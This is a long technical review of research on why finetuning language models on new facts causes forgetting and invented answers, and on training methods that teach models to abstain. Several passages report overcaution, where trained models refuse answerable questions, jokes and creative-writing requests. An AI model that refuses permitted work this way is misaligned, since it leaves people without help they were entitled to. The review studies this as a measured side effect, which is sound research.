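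Kaplan and colleagues say that the account predicts which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much they cause. But if we use the similarities in the table as the overlaps, the account gets one comparison wrong. A million codes with a similarity of 0.45 give $S$ a value of about 200,000, while 10,000 realistic names with a similarity of 0.71 give about 5,000. The codes should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. Perhaps the similarity scores overstate the overlap that matters, because they include features that all names share. Until someone measures that overlap more directly, the account explains the effect of resemblance better than the effect of scale.

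The researchers also looked for interference inside the model by tracking how far its representations of known places moved in a middle layer. In the first pass, these moved by about 5 per cent whether the model was learning codes or realistic names. With codes they moved no further, but with realistic names, the condition with heavy forgetting, the movement reached about 11 per cent.

### Attention to the name in the question

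Most layers of a language model have an attention part, which draws information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and seems to store many facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the damage in a different part of the model than earlier work had, the attention part. They asked whether finetuning on new facts makes a model attend less to the name in a question.

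In one experiment, researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They used further pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts for 2,000 of these people, then finetuned it on questions about half of that group and tested it on the other half. The remaining 1,000 people supplied new facts. When all the finetuning questions about birth years were about these new people, accuracy on known people's birth years was 25.2 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent after finetuning on known facts alone. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for the other three kinds of fact.

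As the share of new facts grew, the model attended less to the person's name when it was about to state the fact, and its accuracy fell. It relied more on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone and so can show that the answer should be a year but not which year.

This could also explain how the damage spreads between tasks. In one set of tests, the researchers trained the model to reason about new people, then changed either the wording or the meaning of the questions:

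| Test questions compared with the training questions | Fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning.

The researchers then tested whether attention was a cause by adding a penalty for changes to the attention output. The penalty substantially reduced the losses on the kind of fact that had been new in training and on a set of real Wikidata questions. On the Wikidata questions, however, attention to the names fell even further than without the penalty. So weaker attention to the names can't be the whole explanation, though changes in attention more generally do seem to contribute.

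Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, trained small models on invented biographies and found that finetuning them on new people quickly erased much of what they knew about the old ones, while their attention patterns changed very little. The researchers also reproduced the main pattern of forgetting in a tiny network with no attention. They concluded that the new facts had mainly corrupted memories in the feed-forward layers.

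Kaplan and colleagues' results fit this better. When they froze the attention weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained only the feed-forward layers, the model forgot as much as when they trained everything, so the damage doesn't require changing the attention weights. The attention patterns could still have changed, because they also depend on the feed-forward layers' output.

### Ways to limit the damage

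The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy on known facts peaks. This worked well for Gekhman and colleagues, but they warn that when a dataset covers many tasks, the best stopping point may differ for each. Stopping early also works only if the damage comes late, and Zucchet and colleagues' models lost much of their old knowledge within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new people. Using less data may help too. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that Llama models finetuned on 1,920 examples answered factual questions up to 14 per cent worse than models finetuned on 240.

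Developers who only want to teach a format can restrict which weights change. Kaplan and colleagues tried this, as well as a method called self-distillation, which lets the model learn new facts while holding its other predictions steady. It has three steps:

1. Train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the format.
2. Freeze a copy of the model at that point, to serve as the teacher.
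3. Continue training on all the data, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities move away from the teacher's.

The new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{distill}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss, $L_{\text{distill}}$ measures the divergence from the teacher's predictions and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

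| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, known facts only | none given | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers preserved old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This method may work less well in larger models. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the researchers had to train only one weight matrix in each attention layer to get the same protection.

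With self-distillation, accuracy on old facts fell only about 2 points from its 93 per cent peak, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. A teacher frozen before any finetuning slowed the learning of new facts, and one frozen after several passes had already begun to forget old ones. The penalty works only if it covers the teacher's most likely answers. In the test with 10,000 realistic place names, applying it to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced the drop in accuracy to about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left the drop at about 10 points, no better than ordinary finetuning. The penalty seems to protect old facts by preserving the ranking of plausible competing answers, such as Italy and Greece.

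Limiting how far the weights could move was much less effective. On the associative-memory account, such limits restrict all weight changes equally, whether or not those changes affect similar facts.

To see whether the remedies worked on ordinary instruction data, Kaplan and colleagues finetuned the same small model on 15,000 Alpaca examples. They wrote questions about facts implied by that data, set some aside, and tested the model on 229 of these that it had known well beforehand. Another language model also compared its replies to 200 instructions with reference answers:

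| Training on Alpaca | Replies preferred to the reference | Final accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| All weights | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Both remedies left the model more accurate than before finetuning, and self-distillation did so without visibly worsening its replies. The small difference between the two preference scores above 50 per cent could be due to chance, because the untrained model's score varied by two points between runs.

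Ordinary finetuning did less damage here than in the controlled tests. Accuracy rose to 86.9 per cent after three passes, then dropped to 80.3 after the fourth and 79.5 after the fifth. The final score was only about six questions out of 229 below the starting one. Stopping after three passes would have avoided the drop, but the researchers chose the stopping point by reply quality, which was best after the fourth pass.

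Dang and colleagues instead added some known facts at the end of training. When these made up 20 per cent of the training data, the model did almost as well on the invented biographies as a model trained only on known facts. The same examples helped less when mixed in throughout training. Even adding 5 per cent at the end helped a lot.

This result suggests that the model still stored some of the facts it could no longer state after finetuning. The examples added at the end were about different people from those in the test, so they couldn't have retaught the missing answers and must have restored the model's access to at least some of them. Gekhman and colleagues had left open whether a model forgets an answer completely or still stores it but fails to produce it.

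### A habit of guessing, or interference between facts?

Gekhman and colleagues saw the losses on unrelated relations as support for the argument that a model learns to answer without grounds when it is trained to copy answers it doesn't know. If learning where obscure places are makes a model worse at naming founders, it has apparently learned something more general than the locations. Kaplan and colleagues, including Gekhman, attributed the forgetting mainly to interference.

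The comparison between realistic names and codes is the best evidence that the damage doesn't come from a general habit of guessing. Both conditions trained the model equally often to answer questions whose answers it couldn't have known. If that habit were the cause, both should have hurt the model's knowledge of real places about equally, but the codes did almost no harm.

This is stronger evidence against a habit of guessing on every question than against a habit of guessing only on some. A model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from "Milan", so it might learn to guess when a question contains a code and still retrieve facts about real cities. Realistic names would make the two cases harder to separate, so the model would start guessing about real cities too. That would also explain the graded losses, since the habit would carry over more often the more a new name resembled a real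 one. This is plausible because Kang and colleagues showed that models can learn a separate way of answering unfamiliar questions.

The success of self-distillation doesn't settle the matter either, because its penalty holds back changes in the model's answers, which would include a new habit of guessing. Gekhman and colleagues tried another remedy, replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7 per cent of test questions at its best stopping point and 55.6 per cent after 50 passes, and its accuracy on those it answered stayed at 61.8 per cent. The new targets removed both the unfamiliar facts and the practice in guessing, so either could have caused the damage.

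The timing of the losses is some evidence that finetuning disrupts the model more broadly than interference from newly learned facts would. Dang and colleagues saw accuracy fall by half after only three passes through their data, although they report that the model needs about 20 to learn most of the new facts. Zucchet and colleagues also saw heavy losses before the model had learned much. In both cases, the model may have been losing its ability to retrieve facts before it had learned new ones that could interfere. However, an update too small to teach a new fact can still disturb an old one.

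Neither side's main experiment tests fabrication. Kaplan and colleagues score only facts that the model knew before finetuning, so their results can't show whether it became more likely to invent answers to questions it could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues include such questions in their overall accuracy, but the model gets almost all of them wrong before and after training, so a change in how often it guesses would hardly affect the score. Interference could therefore explain most factual forgetting even if the model also learns to fabricate by imitating the example answers.

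Finetuning can also make a model less likely to admit ignorance. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to decline some questions, on questions with factual answers. They then asked it questions that have no correct answer, including some about things that don't exist. The model declined these much less often than before and invented plausible answers instead.

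The finetuned model apparently still contained information about which questions it couldn't answer. The researchers fitted a simple formula to the original model's internal representations to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and it worked almost as well on the finetuned model. About 60 training steps on examples of honest answers also brought back much of the lost behaviour. Restoring selected weights to their original values, with a small correction, raised the model's score for recognising questions about non-existent things from 35.5 to 71.9 out of 100. Its accuracy on the finetuning task barely changed, from 30.7 to 30.3 per cent.

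This looks much more like a learned habit than a loss of stored knowledge. But Shi and colleagues didn't separate training questions the model could already answer from those it couldn't, so the habit may have come from constant practice in answering, whether or not the facts were new. A better test would finetune three copies of one model: one on known facts, one on new facts with realistic names, and one on new facts with codes instead of names. It would then count how often each copy invented an answer when it was free to say "I don't know".

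## Can better training answers stop a model from inventing facts?

Better training answers can make a model invent far fewer facts, but in most experiments the model also stated fewer true ones. Researchers have mainly tried training the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it can't answer, and removing facts it doesn't know from the training answers. Both methods should work better if the model already has an internal signal that separates what it knows from what it doesn't.

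### An internal signal for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 models. They tested the models on details about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two details about a subject right, they called the subject known, and if it got them all wrong, unknown. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal representation into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. For each direction they calculated

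$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where the two terms are the shares of known and unknown subjects on which the direction is active. A direction that is active on every known subject and no unknown one scores 1.

A few directions, mostly in the middle layers, scored well for all four kinds of subject. One is active on "Michael Jordan". Another is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song.

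The researchers found these directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, then tested them in the chat version. When they amplified the "unknown" direction, the 2-billion-parameter chat model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It even declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, it refused much less often. Amplifying the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it made the model invent a birth date for a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

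This suggests that chat finetuning links refusals to a signal that pretraining has already produced. However, the researchers needed a change about twice the size of the representation itself to get these effects, which were weaker in two larger models.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is on by default leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that suppress this circuit. The model declines to answer questions about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, because the circuit stays on. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features themselves, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

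The mechanism can also fail on its own. If the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, that recognition may still suppress its default of declining to answer, and the model then makes something up. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Both studies found a signal that tracks familiar names, but most questions are about particular facts. A model may be able to correctly name a footballer's club but not his birthplace. Training can build on the signal, but it also has to teach the model when a familiar name is not enough to answer the question.

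### "I don't know" as a training answer

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, developed an early version of the labelling approach. It has four steps:

1. The base model answers every training question once.
2. The researchers mark a question as certain if the answer matches the reference, and as uncertain if it doesn't.
3. They keep the correct answer as the target and add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it.
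4. They finetune the model in the usual way on the answer and the added words.

In this main version, the model still trains on facts it doesn't know and only learns to attach a warning. A variant replaces the answer to each uncertain question with a phrase such as "It is not known". The table compares the variant with ordinary finetuning for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. ParaRel contains short factual questions, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions. The last column is the product of the two before it.

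| Test | Ordinary finetuning: correct | Variant: questions answered | Variant: accuracy when answering | Variant: correct, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subject areas as training | 66.5% | 44.0% | 87.1% | 38.3% |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 41.8% | 30.2% | 76.1% | 23.0% |
| MMLU, same subject areas as training | 43.0% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 24.4% |
| MMLU, new subject areas | 51.2% | 48.3% | 67.3% | 32.5% |

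In the first row, wrong answers fell from 33.5 to 5.7 per 100 questions, but correct answers also fell, from 66.5 to 38.3. The labels probably caused part of the drop in correct answers. The base model answered 41.5 per cent of these test questions correctly, so labels based on its first attempt would mark as unknown many questions that a finetuned model could answer.

With the main version, the 13-billion-parameter model also refused 98 per cent of questions about things that don't exist, compared with 2 per cent after ordinary finetuning. One question asked about the lifespan of an invented animal called the Leogoteo. But this test contained only unanswerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

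Developers can also label questions without knowing the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as uncertain, which generally worked at least as well as comparing answers with a reference. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) measures how much the answers differ in meaning. If they differ a lot, the training target is "I don't know the answer"; otherwise it is the model's own usual answer. This approach fails when a model is consistently wrong. If the model names the same wrong birthplace ten times, the method treats the question as known and trains the model to repeat the error.

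### Degrees of knowledge

A single attempt can also misjudge what a model knows. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead samples five answers to each question, with different worked examples in the prompt, and uses the share that are correct as a knowledge score, $k$. Each training example then counts towards the loss with the weight

$$w = \frac{5k + 1}{6}$$

so a fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and a fact it never gets right has a weight of about 0.17. If the score is zero, the target also ends with a special "don't know" token. As in the main version of R-Tuning, the model gives an answer and then flags it as doubtful.

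The researchers compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same token for both. One can calculate the last column below from their published figures for accuracy, false alarms and the precision of the flags:

| Test | Method | Correct answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
| | Knowledge score | 11% | 56% |
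| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
| | Knowledge score | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| | Knowledge score | 4% | 22% |

The new method flagged far fewer correct answers as doubtful, but it missed many more wrong ones. On the science questions, it left about 78 per cent of its wrong answers unflagged. It isn't clearly better for every use, because a doctor might accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous error, while someone playing a quiz might not. Accuracy differed from that of ordinary finetuning by at most two percentage points.

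The labels depended heavily on how strictly the researchers marked the five answers. When they required an exact match with the reference, 40 per cent of the science questions scored zero, compared with 14 per cent when another language model judged whether the meaning was right. Strict marking taught the model to express doubt about 19 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 4 per cent when answers were marked on meaning.

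*Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the same problem in abstention training generally, which can leave a model too cautious or still prone to hallucinate. It proposes choosing the labels according to the model's internal beliefs.

### Training on terms that don't exist

In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) write questions about things no model could know, so they don't have to estimate what a model knows. They collected 676 invented terms, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", and checked that none appeared in three search engines or a large text collection. Each question about an invented term also mentions a real one. The target answer explains the real term and states that the invented one doesn't seem to exist. The data also includes questions that use only real terms, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

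The study is unusually well controlled. The researchers finetuned base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B with 100 different training settings. They ran each setting twice, once on ordinary instruction data and once with about 13 per cent of it replaced by the new examples, for a total of 800 runs. The table shows the typical (median) change in percentage points:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
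|---|---|---|
| Handling questions with invented terms | +0.2 to +1.2 | +25.0 to +25.9 |
| FActScore (share of true claims in longer answers) | +0.4 to +0.9 | +0.6 to +0.7 |
| MMLU | −0.3 | −0.3 to −0.4 |
| Safety | −0.6 to −1.9 | −0.5 to −2.3 |

Gemma became much better at rejecting invented terms, but the accuracy of its claims about real subjects rose by less than one percentage point. A model can apparently learn to detect a suspicious name without learning to detect when it lacks a fact about a real person, such as a birthplace.

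The fall in safety scores was statistically significant only for the base models. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the examples teach a model to decline when it is uncertain and otherwise to help as much as it can. Models are often confident about harmful subjects, and the new data contains no refusals of harmful requests, so the model helps with those too.

When a model learns to decline questions in one setting, the skill often transfers poorly to another. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that it is hard to teach models to abstain across subject areas through instruction tuning. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models of the time on 20 sets of questions they should have declined to answer. The share they declined ranged from nearly all on one set to almost none on another, and larger models did no better.

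### Training a model on its own answers

The other approach changes the facts in the targets. Lin and colleagues developed FLAME because more accurate targets had made their model less accurate. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model write biographies with and without access to retrieved documents. With documents, 55.4 per cent of its claims were true, compared with 39.1 per cent without. The researchers then finetuned one copy of the model on each set of biographies and tested both copies without documents:

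| Source of the training biographies | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |

Training on the better biographies added about two more false claims to the model's answers and almost no true ones. This fits the argument that a model learns to go beyond its knowledge by copying facts it doesn't know. But the difference is small, and even the copy trained on the model's own biographies did slightly worse than the base model.

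FLAME applies this idea to ordinary instruction data. A language model first sorts the instructions into those that need factual answers and those that don't. For the factual ones, the base model writes new training answers, using five similar instructions with human answers as examples. The others, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human answers because they don't depend on factual knowledge.

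But a base model's own answers can be wrong. If it writes that a Danish archer is a Swedish singer, FLAME trains it to repeat the error. FLAME also discards any fact in the human answer that the model had learned but left out of its own answer.

### Cutting uncertain claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, keep the human answers but remove individual claims. Their method, UNIT, looks at which other tokens the base model might have written at each point in a claim. It ignores alternatives that would change the subject and compares those that keep the meaning with those that contradict it:

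$$r_t = \frac{P_{\text{same meaning}}}{P_{\text{same meaning}} + P_{\text{contradicting}}}, \qquad U = 1 - \prod_t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's confidence in the meaning at token $t$, and $U$ is its uncertainty about the whole claim.

Suppose a training answer states that Paris has a population of 2 million. Just before the number, the base model gives "2" a probability of 0.4, "two" 0.1, "3" 0.3, "5" 0.1 and "about" 0.1. "2" and "two" agree with the claim, "3" and "5" contradict it, and "about" does neither, so it is left out. The confidence is the share of the remaining probability that agrees with the claim, which is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. If the rest of the claim has a confidence of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 1 − 0.56, or 0.44.

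UNIT removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the dataset, and a language model rewrites the remaining claims in each answer as fluent text. If an answer has no claims left, the model is trained to apologise instead. Wu and colleagues tested this on LFRQA, a set of detailed human answers to questions in fields such as biomedicine and finance. After ordinary finetuning, 50.2 per cent of the claims in biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B were true. Finetuning on the shortened answers raised this to 70.5 per cent but lowered the model's informativeness score from 15.6 to 10.0. Truthfulness also rose in every other combination of model and data, though usually by less for the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which presumably knew more of the facts already.

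The fixed quarter is a rather arbitrary cut-off, because it ignores how much of the dataset the model had already learned. If the model had learned all of it, the cut-off would still remove true, familiar claims, and if it had learned very little, many unfamiliar claims would remain. The measure can also fail when one statement depends on another. If a solution wrongly gives $a = 3$ and then correctly calculates $b = a + 1 = 4$, the second step looks certain even though it follows from an error. The researchers therefore used UNIT only for information-seeking questions.

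A second version preserves the detail of the original answers by keeping every claim, and it lists the doubtful ones at the end. The user still reads the false statements but knows which claims to check.

### Keeping only what the model can recall

Becker and colleagues compared these methods on one dataset, OASST1, and added their own, called Recall Rewrite. It tests each claim by asking the base model about it:

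1. A stronger language model splits a human answer into separate claims and picks out those that depend on knowledge.
2. It writes five questions about each of these claims.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The stronger model checks whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions have a supporting answer and no more than two have a contradicting one.
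6. The stronger model rewrites the human answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Asking several questions guards against a badly worded one that gives away the answer. Tolerating contradictions allows for questions so vague that they have more than one right answer.

About 21 per cent of the claims that depend on knowledge counted as unknown to Qwen 3 4B, a base model with 4 billion parameters. One was the true claim that dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe. In all ten of its answers, the base model gave 27 per cent, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The rewritten training answer still explains what dark matter is but leaves out the figure. Of the 3,467 rewritten answers, 302 became refusals.

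Some of these decisions were clearly mistakes. The method removed the statement that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, although nine of the base model's ten answers gave the right year. The questions also asked for the city, and in three cases the model named the wrong one. In another example, a user said that all pizzas are food and that they had eaten no food that day, then asked whether they had eaten any pizza. The rewriting model refused to answer, even though it had no claims to remove.

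### Fewer false claims, but fewer true ones too

Becker and colleagues finetuned Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and asked it for biographies of 500 people:

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
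| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME did not help. The team's other method, Evidence Rewrite, removes claims from the base model's answers if Wikipedia doesn't support them. This raised the share of supported claims from 34.0 to 37.8 per cent, and to 42.3 per cent when the base model also wrote longer drafts first. So errors in the base model's own answers were probably part of the problem with FLAME, and they may matter more in a small model than in the 70-billion-parameter one Lin and colleagues designed it for.

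This version of FActScore counts a refusal as a completely correct answer, so a model that refused all 500 requests would score 100. Recall Rewrite scored 76.4, more than twice as high as ordinary finetuning, but 50.4 of those points come from its 252 refusals. The 248 biographies it wrote scored about 52 on average.

The share of claims supported leaves out refusals, so a model can raise it by refusing to write about obscure people, even if its other biographies don't improve. The team's comparison of the same 248 people separates the two effects. The ordinary model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims per biography, so 48.5 per cent were true. After Recall Rewrite, the averages were 10.3 and 8.0, so about 56 per cent were true. Of the 20-point rise in the table, about 12 points came from refusing the harder cases and about 8 from better answers to the rest.

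Overall, false claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while true claims roughly halved. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a false claim is. UNIT is less drastic. It raised the share of supported claims by 9 percentage points and lost almost no true ones.

Most of the refusals were sensible. The ordinary model answered 248 of the 252 requests that Recall Rewrite refused, and in 224 of those answers fewer than 40 per cent of the claims were true. Its biography of Maja Jager, a Danish archer, described a Swedish singer who had won a television talent show. Only one of the answers, about the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was more than 70 per cent true.

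The effect was smaller on WildHalu, a test with 500 subjects ranging from computing to geography, many of them better known. The share of claims supported rose from 76.6 to 84.2 per cent, and the number of refusals rose from 2 to 55. The model was more often wrong to refuse on this test. For example, it declined to describe Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, although the ordinary model had made 21 claims about it, all of them true.

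The method makes the model guess less often, but when the new model does guess, it can be as unreliable as before. For example, it described Glaceon, a Pokémon character, as having wings and made more false claims about it than the ordinary model had.

A model may be able to refuse often without losing a large share of its true claims. Qwen 3 Instruct, the official chat model built from the same base, refused to write 243 biographies but made 6,100 supported claims, more than twice as many as the Recall Rewrite model. It went through much more training on much more data, so the comparison doesn't show which part of that training caused the difference.

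### The same refusals with different facts around them

Recall Rewrite changes two things at once, because it removes unknown facts and adds refusals. The added refusals might explain the whole result. To find out, Becker and colleagues built three training sets with the same prompts, the same 302 refusals and the same number of ordinary answers (1,777). They varied only which of the claims that depend on knowledge stayed in the ordinary answers:

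| Known claims among those kept | Claims per training answer | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Share of claims supported | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| Half | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| None | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on 302 examples of refusing, but only one of them refused often. This is probably because models learn when to refuse from what distinguishes the refusals from the ordinary answers. If every fact in the ordinary answers is familiar, the model can learn to answer when it knows the facts and refuse when it doesn't. If half of those facts are unfamiliar, some examples respond to unfamiliar questions with a refusal and others with a confident statement, so the model is less likely to learn to refuse when it doesn't know the answer.

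This is some of the best evidence that training a model to copy unfamiliar facts teaches it to fabricate. The experiments on forgetting did not settle that question, but here the unfamiliar facts changed how the model answered questions about people it had mostly learned little about. The result also agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that "I don't know" labels work only when they match gaps in the model's knowledge.

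However, the training sets also differed in answer length. Unknown claims are rarer than known ones, so the answers with no known claims were shorter, averaging 12.6 claims instead of 16.5. Longer training answers seem unlikely to make a model refuse 50 times as often, but the experiment can't rule out some effect. The test also used only one base model and one dataset.

It is also unclear how many unknown claims the training data can contain before the benefit is lost. Training with half the claims known was hardly better than training with none known, at least for the share of claims supported. In the original human answers, about 79 per cent of the claims that depend on knowledge were known, and the team tested nothing between half and all. If a few unknown claims are enough to undo the effect, developers will need very accurate estimates of what a model knows.

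The number of refusals in the training data also matters. With the same filter but only 100 refusals, the model refused 66 biographies instead of 252, and 43.9 per cent of its claims were supported. So the facts in the other answers seem to determine whether a model learns when to refuse, and the number of refusal examples affects how readily it does so.

### Refusing too much, and the cost of checking

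A model can also learn to refuse questions it could answer. Becker and colleagues tested this with UnknownBench, which has three sets of questions, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable ones. One can work out the rates below from their published precision and recall:

| Questions | Unanswerable questions refused, ordinary → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused, ordinary → Recall Rewrite |
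|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real questions with invented words inserted | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

On questions with false premises, the model gained 7 points from correct refusals but lost 11 from wrong ones. It did better on invented concepts, gaining 22 points and losing 15. In the last set, it refused nearly half the questions it should have answered.

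Some false refusals had nothing to do with knowledge. In a test of following instructions, the model refused 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing such as jokes, poems and riddles. The rewriting model had turned the answers to "Tell me a funny joke!" and similar requests into refusals, and the finetuned model learned to refuse them too. This looks fixable, and developers could start with the team's suggestion of forbidding the rewriting model to write a refusal when it has removed no claims. The finetuned model never refused school mathematics problems, and its average score across four general tests was only 0.9 points lower than after ordinary finetuning.

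Rewriting the 3,468 examples cost $43.98 in fees for the stronger model, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, rewriting the 2.15 million examples in Dolci Instruct, Olmo 3's chat dataset, would cost about $27,000. A large developer could afford that, but the estimate excludes the computing needed for the base model to answer five questions twice for each claim. Developers would also have to repeat the process for every new base model, because each one has learned different facts. Becker and colleagues consider the method more useful for diagnosis than as a complete way to prepare large datasets.

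### How later finetuning can undo abstention

A model that has learned to abstain from questions it can't answer can lose that ability when it is finetuned on new facts, for example when a company trains a chat model on facts about its own products. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, imitated this with two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on invented facts or on news from after the models' pretraining, then asked unrelated questions that the models shouldn't have been able to answer.

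Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model handled such questions well. When asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025, it replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. The correct answer was Pope Francis. After full finetuning on invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy", and after finetuning with LoRA, it answered "Ringo Starr's".

Human judges scored how often each model appropriately admitted that it didn't know:

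| Training method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0–13% | 5–15% |
| R-Tuning | 0–2% | 5–19% |
| Mixing in examples of unseen questions | 49–81% | 64–78% |
| SEAT | 95–98% | 99–100% |

The ranges cover the three sets of new facts. An earlier version of the paper, *Don't Make It Up*, calls the lost ability "ignorance awareness".

SEAT, the team's remedy, changes the training method and leaves the target answers as they are. It freezes most of the weights, chosen at random. It also makes a copy of each training example in which an invented name replaces the real subject, and penalises the model if its predictions for that copy move away from those of the original model:

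$$L = L_{\text{facts}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{facts}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\tilde{x}$ is the example with the invented name and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the company's data gives the price of one product, the model learns that price but should still answer "I don't know" when asked for the price of a similarly named product. The penalty resembles self-distillation, which protects old facts, but SEAT applies the penalty to questions the model should decline to answer.

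Models trained with SEAT still reproduced the new facts almost perfectly. The method needs no examples of good refusals, which helps companies that adapt someone else's model and can't see how its developer taught it to abstain. But SEAT can only preserve a model's existing ability to abstain, so it wouldn't teach a base model to say "I don't know".

Shen and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of questions they could and couldn't answer. The two groups were clearly separate before finetuning but overlapped after full finetuning. Shi and colleagues, however, found that the distinction largely survived finetuning. The results may be compatible, because Shen and colleagues plotted only a few of the representations' many dimensions, and the information could survive in others.

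## What do preference training and reinforcement learning add?

Preference training and reinforcement learning (RL) train models on ratings of answers as better or worse, so they can penalize a wrong guess more than an admission of ignorance. With suitable rewards, models invent fewer facts, partly because they decline more questions, but rewarding answers for sounding knowledgeable can encourage fabrication. RL also tends to damage a model's existing abilities less than supervised finetuning does.

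### Scoring the model's own answers

SFT shows the model a finished answer, whereas RL scores answers that the model has written itself. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, a common form of the loss is

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -A(x, y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

averaged over answers that the model has written. Here $\pi$ is the model's probability for the answer, and $A$, the advantage, compares the answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

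Suppose a model doesn't know that an obscure chemist was born in Leeds. Half the time it answers "Graz", and half the time it says "I don't know". If a wrong answer earns −3 points and an abstention earns 0, the average is −1.5. The guess scores 1.5 points below average and the abstention 1.5 above, so reinforcement learning shifts probability from the guess to the abstention. SFT with "Leeds" as the target would make both replies less likely, even the honest "I don't know".

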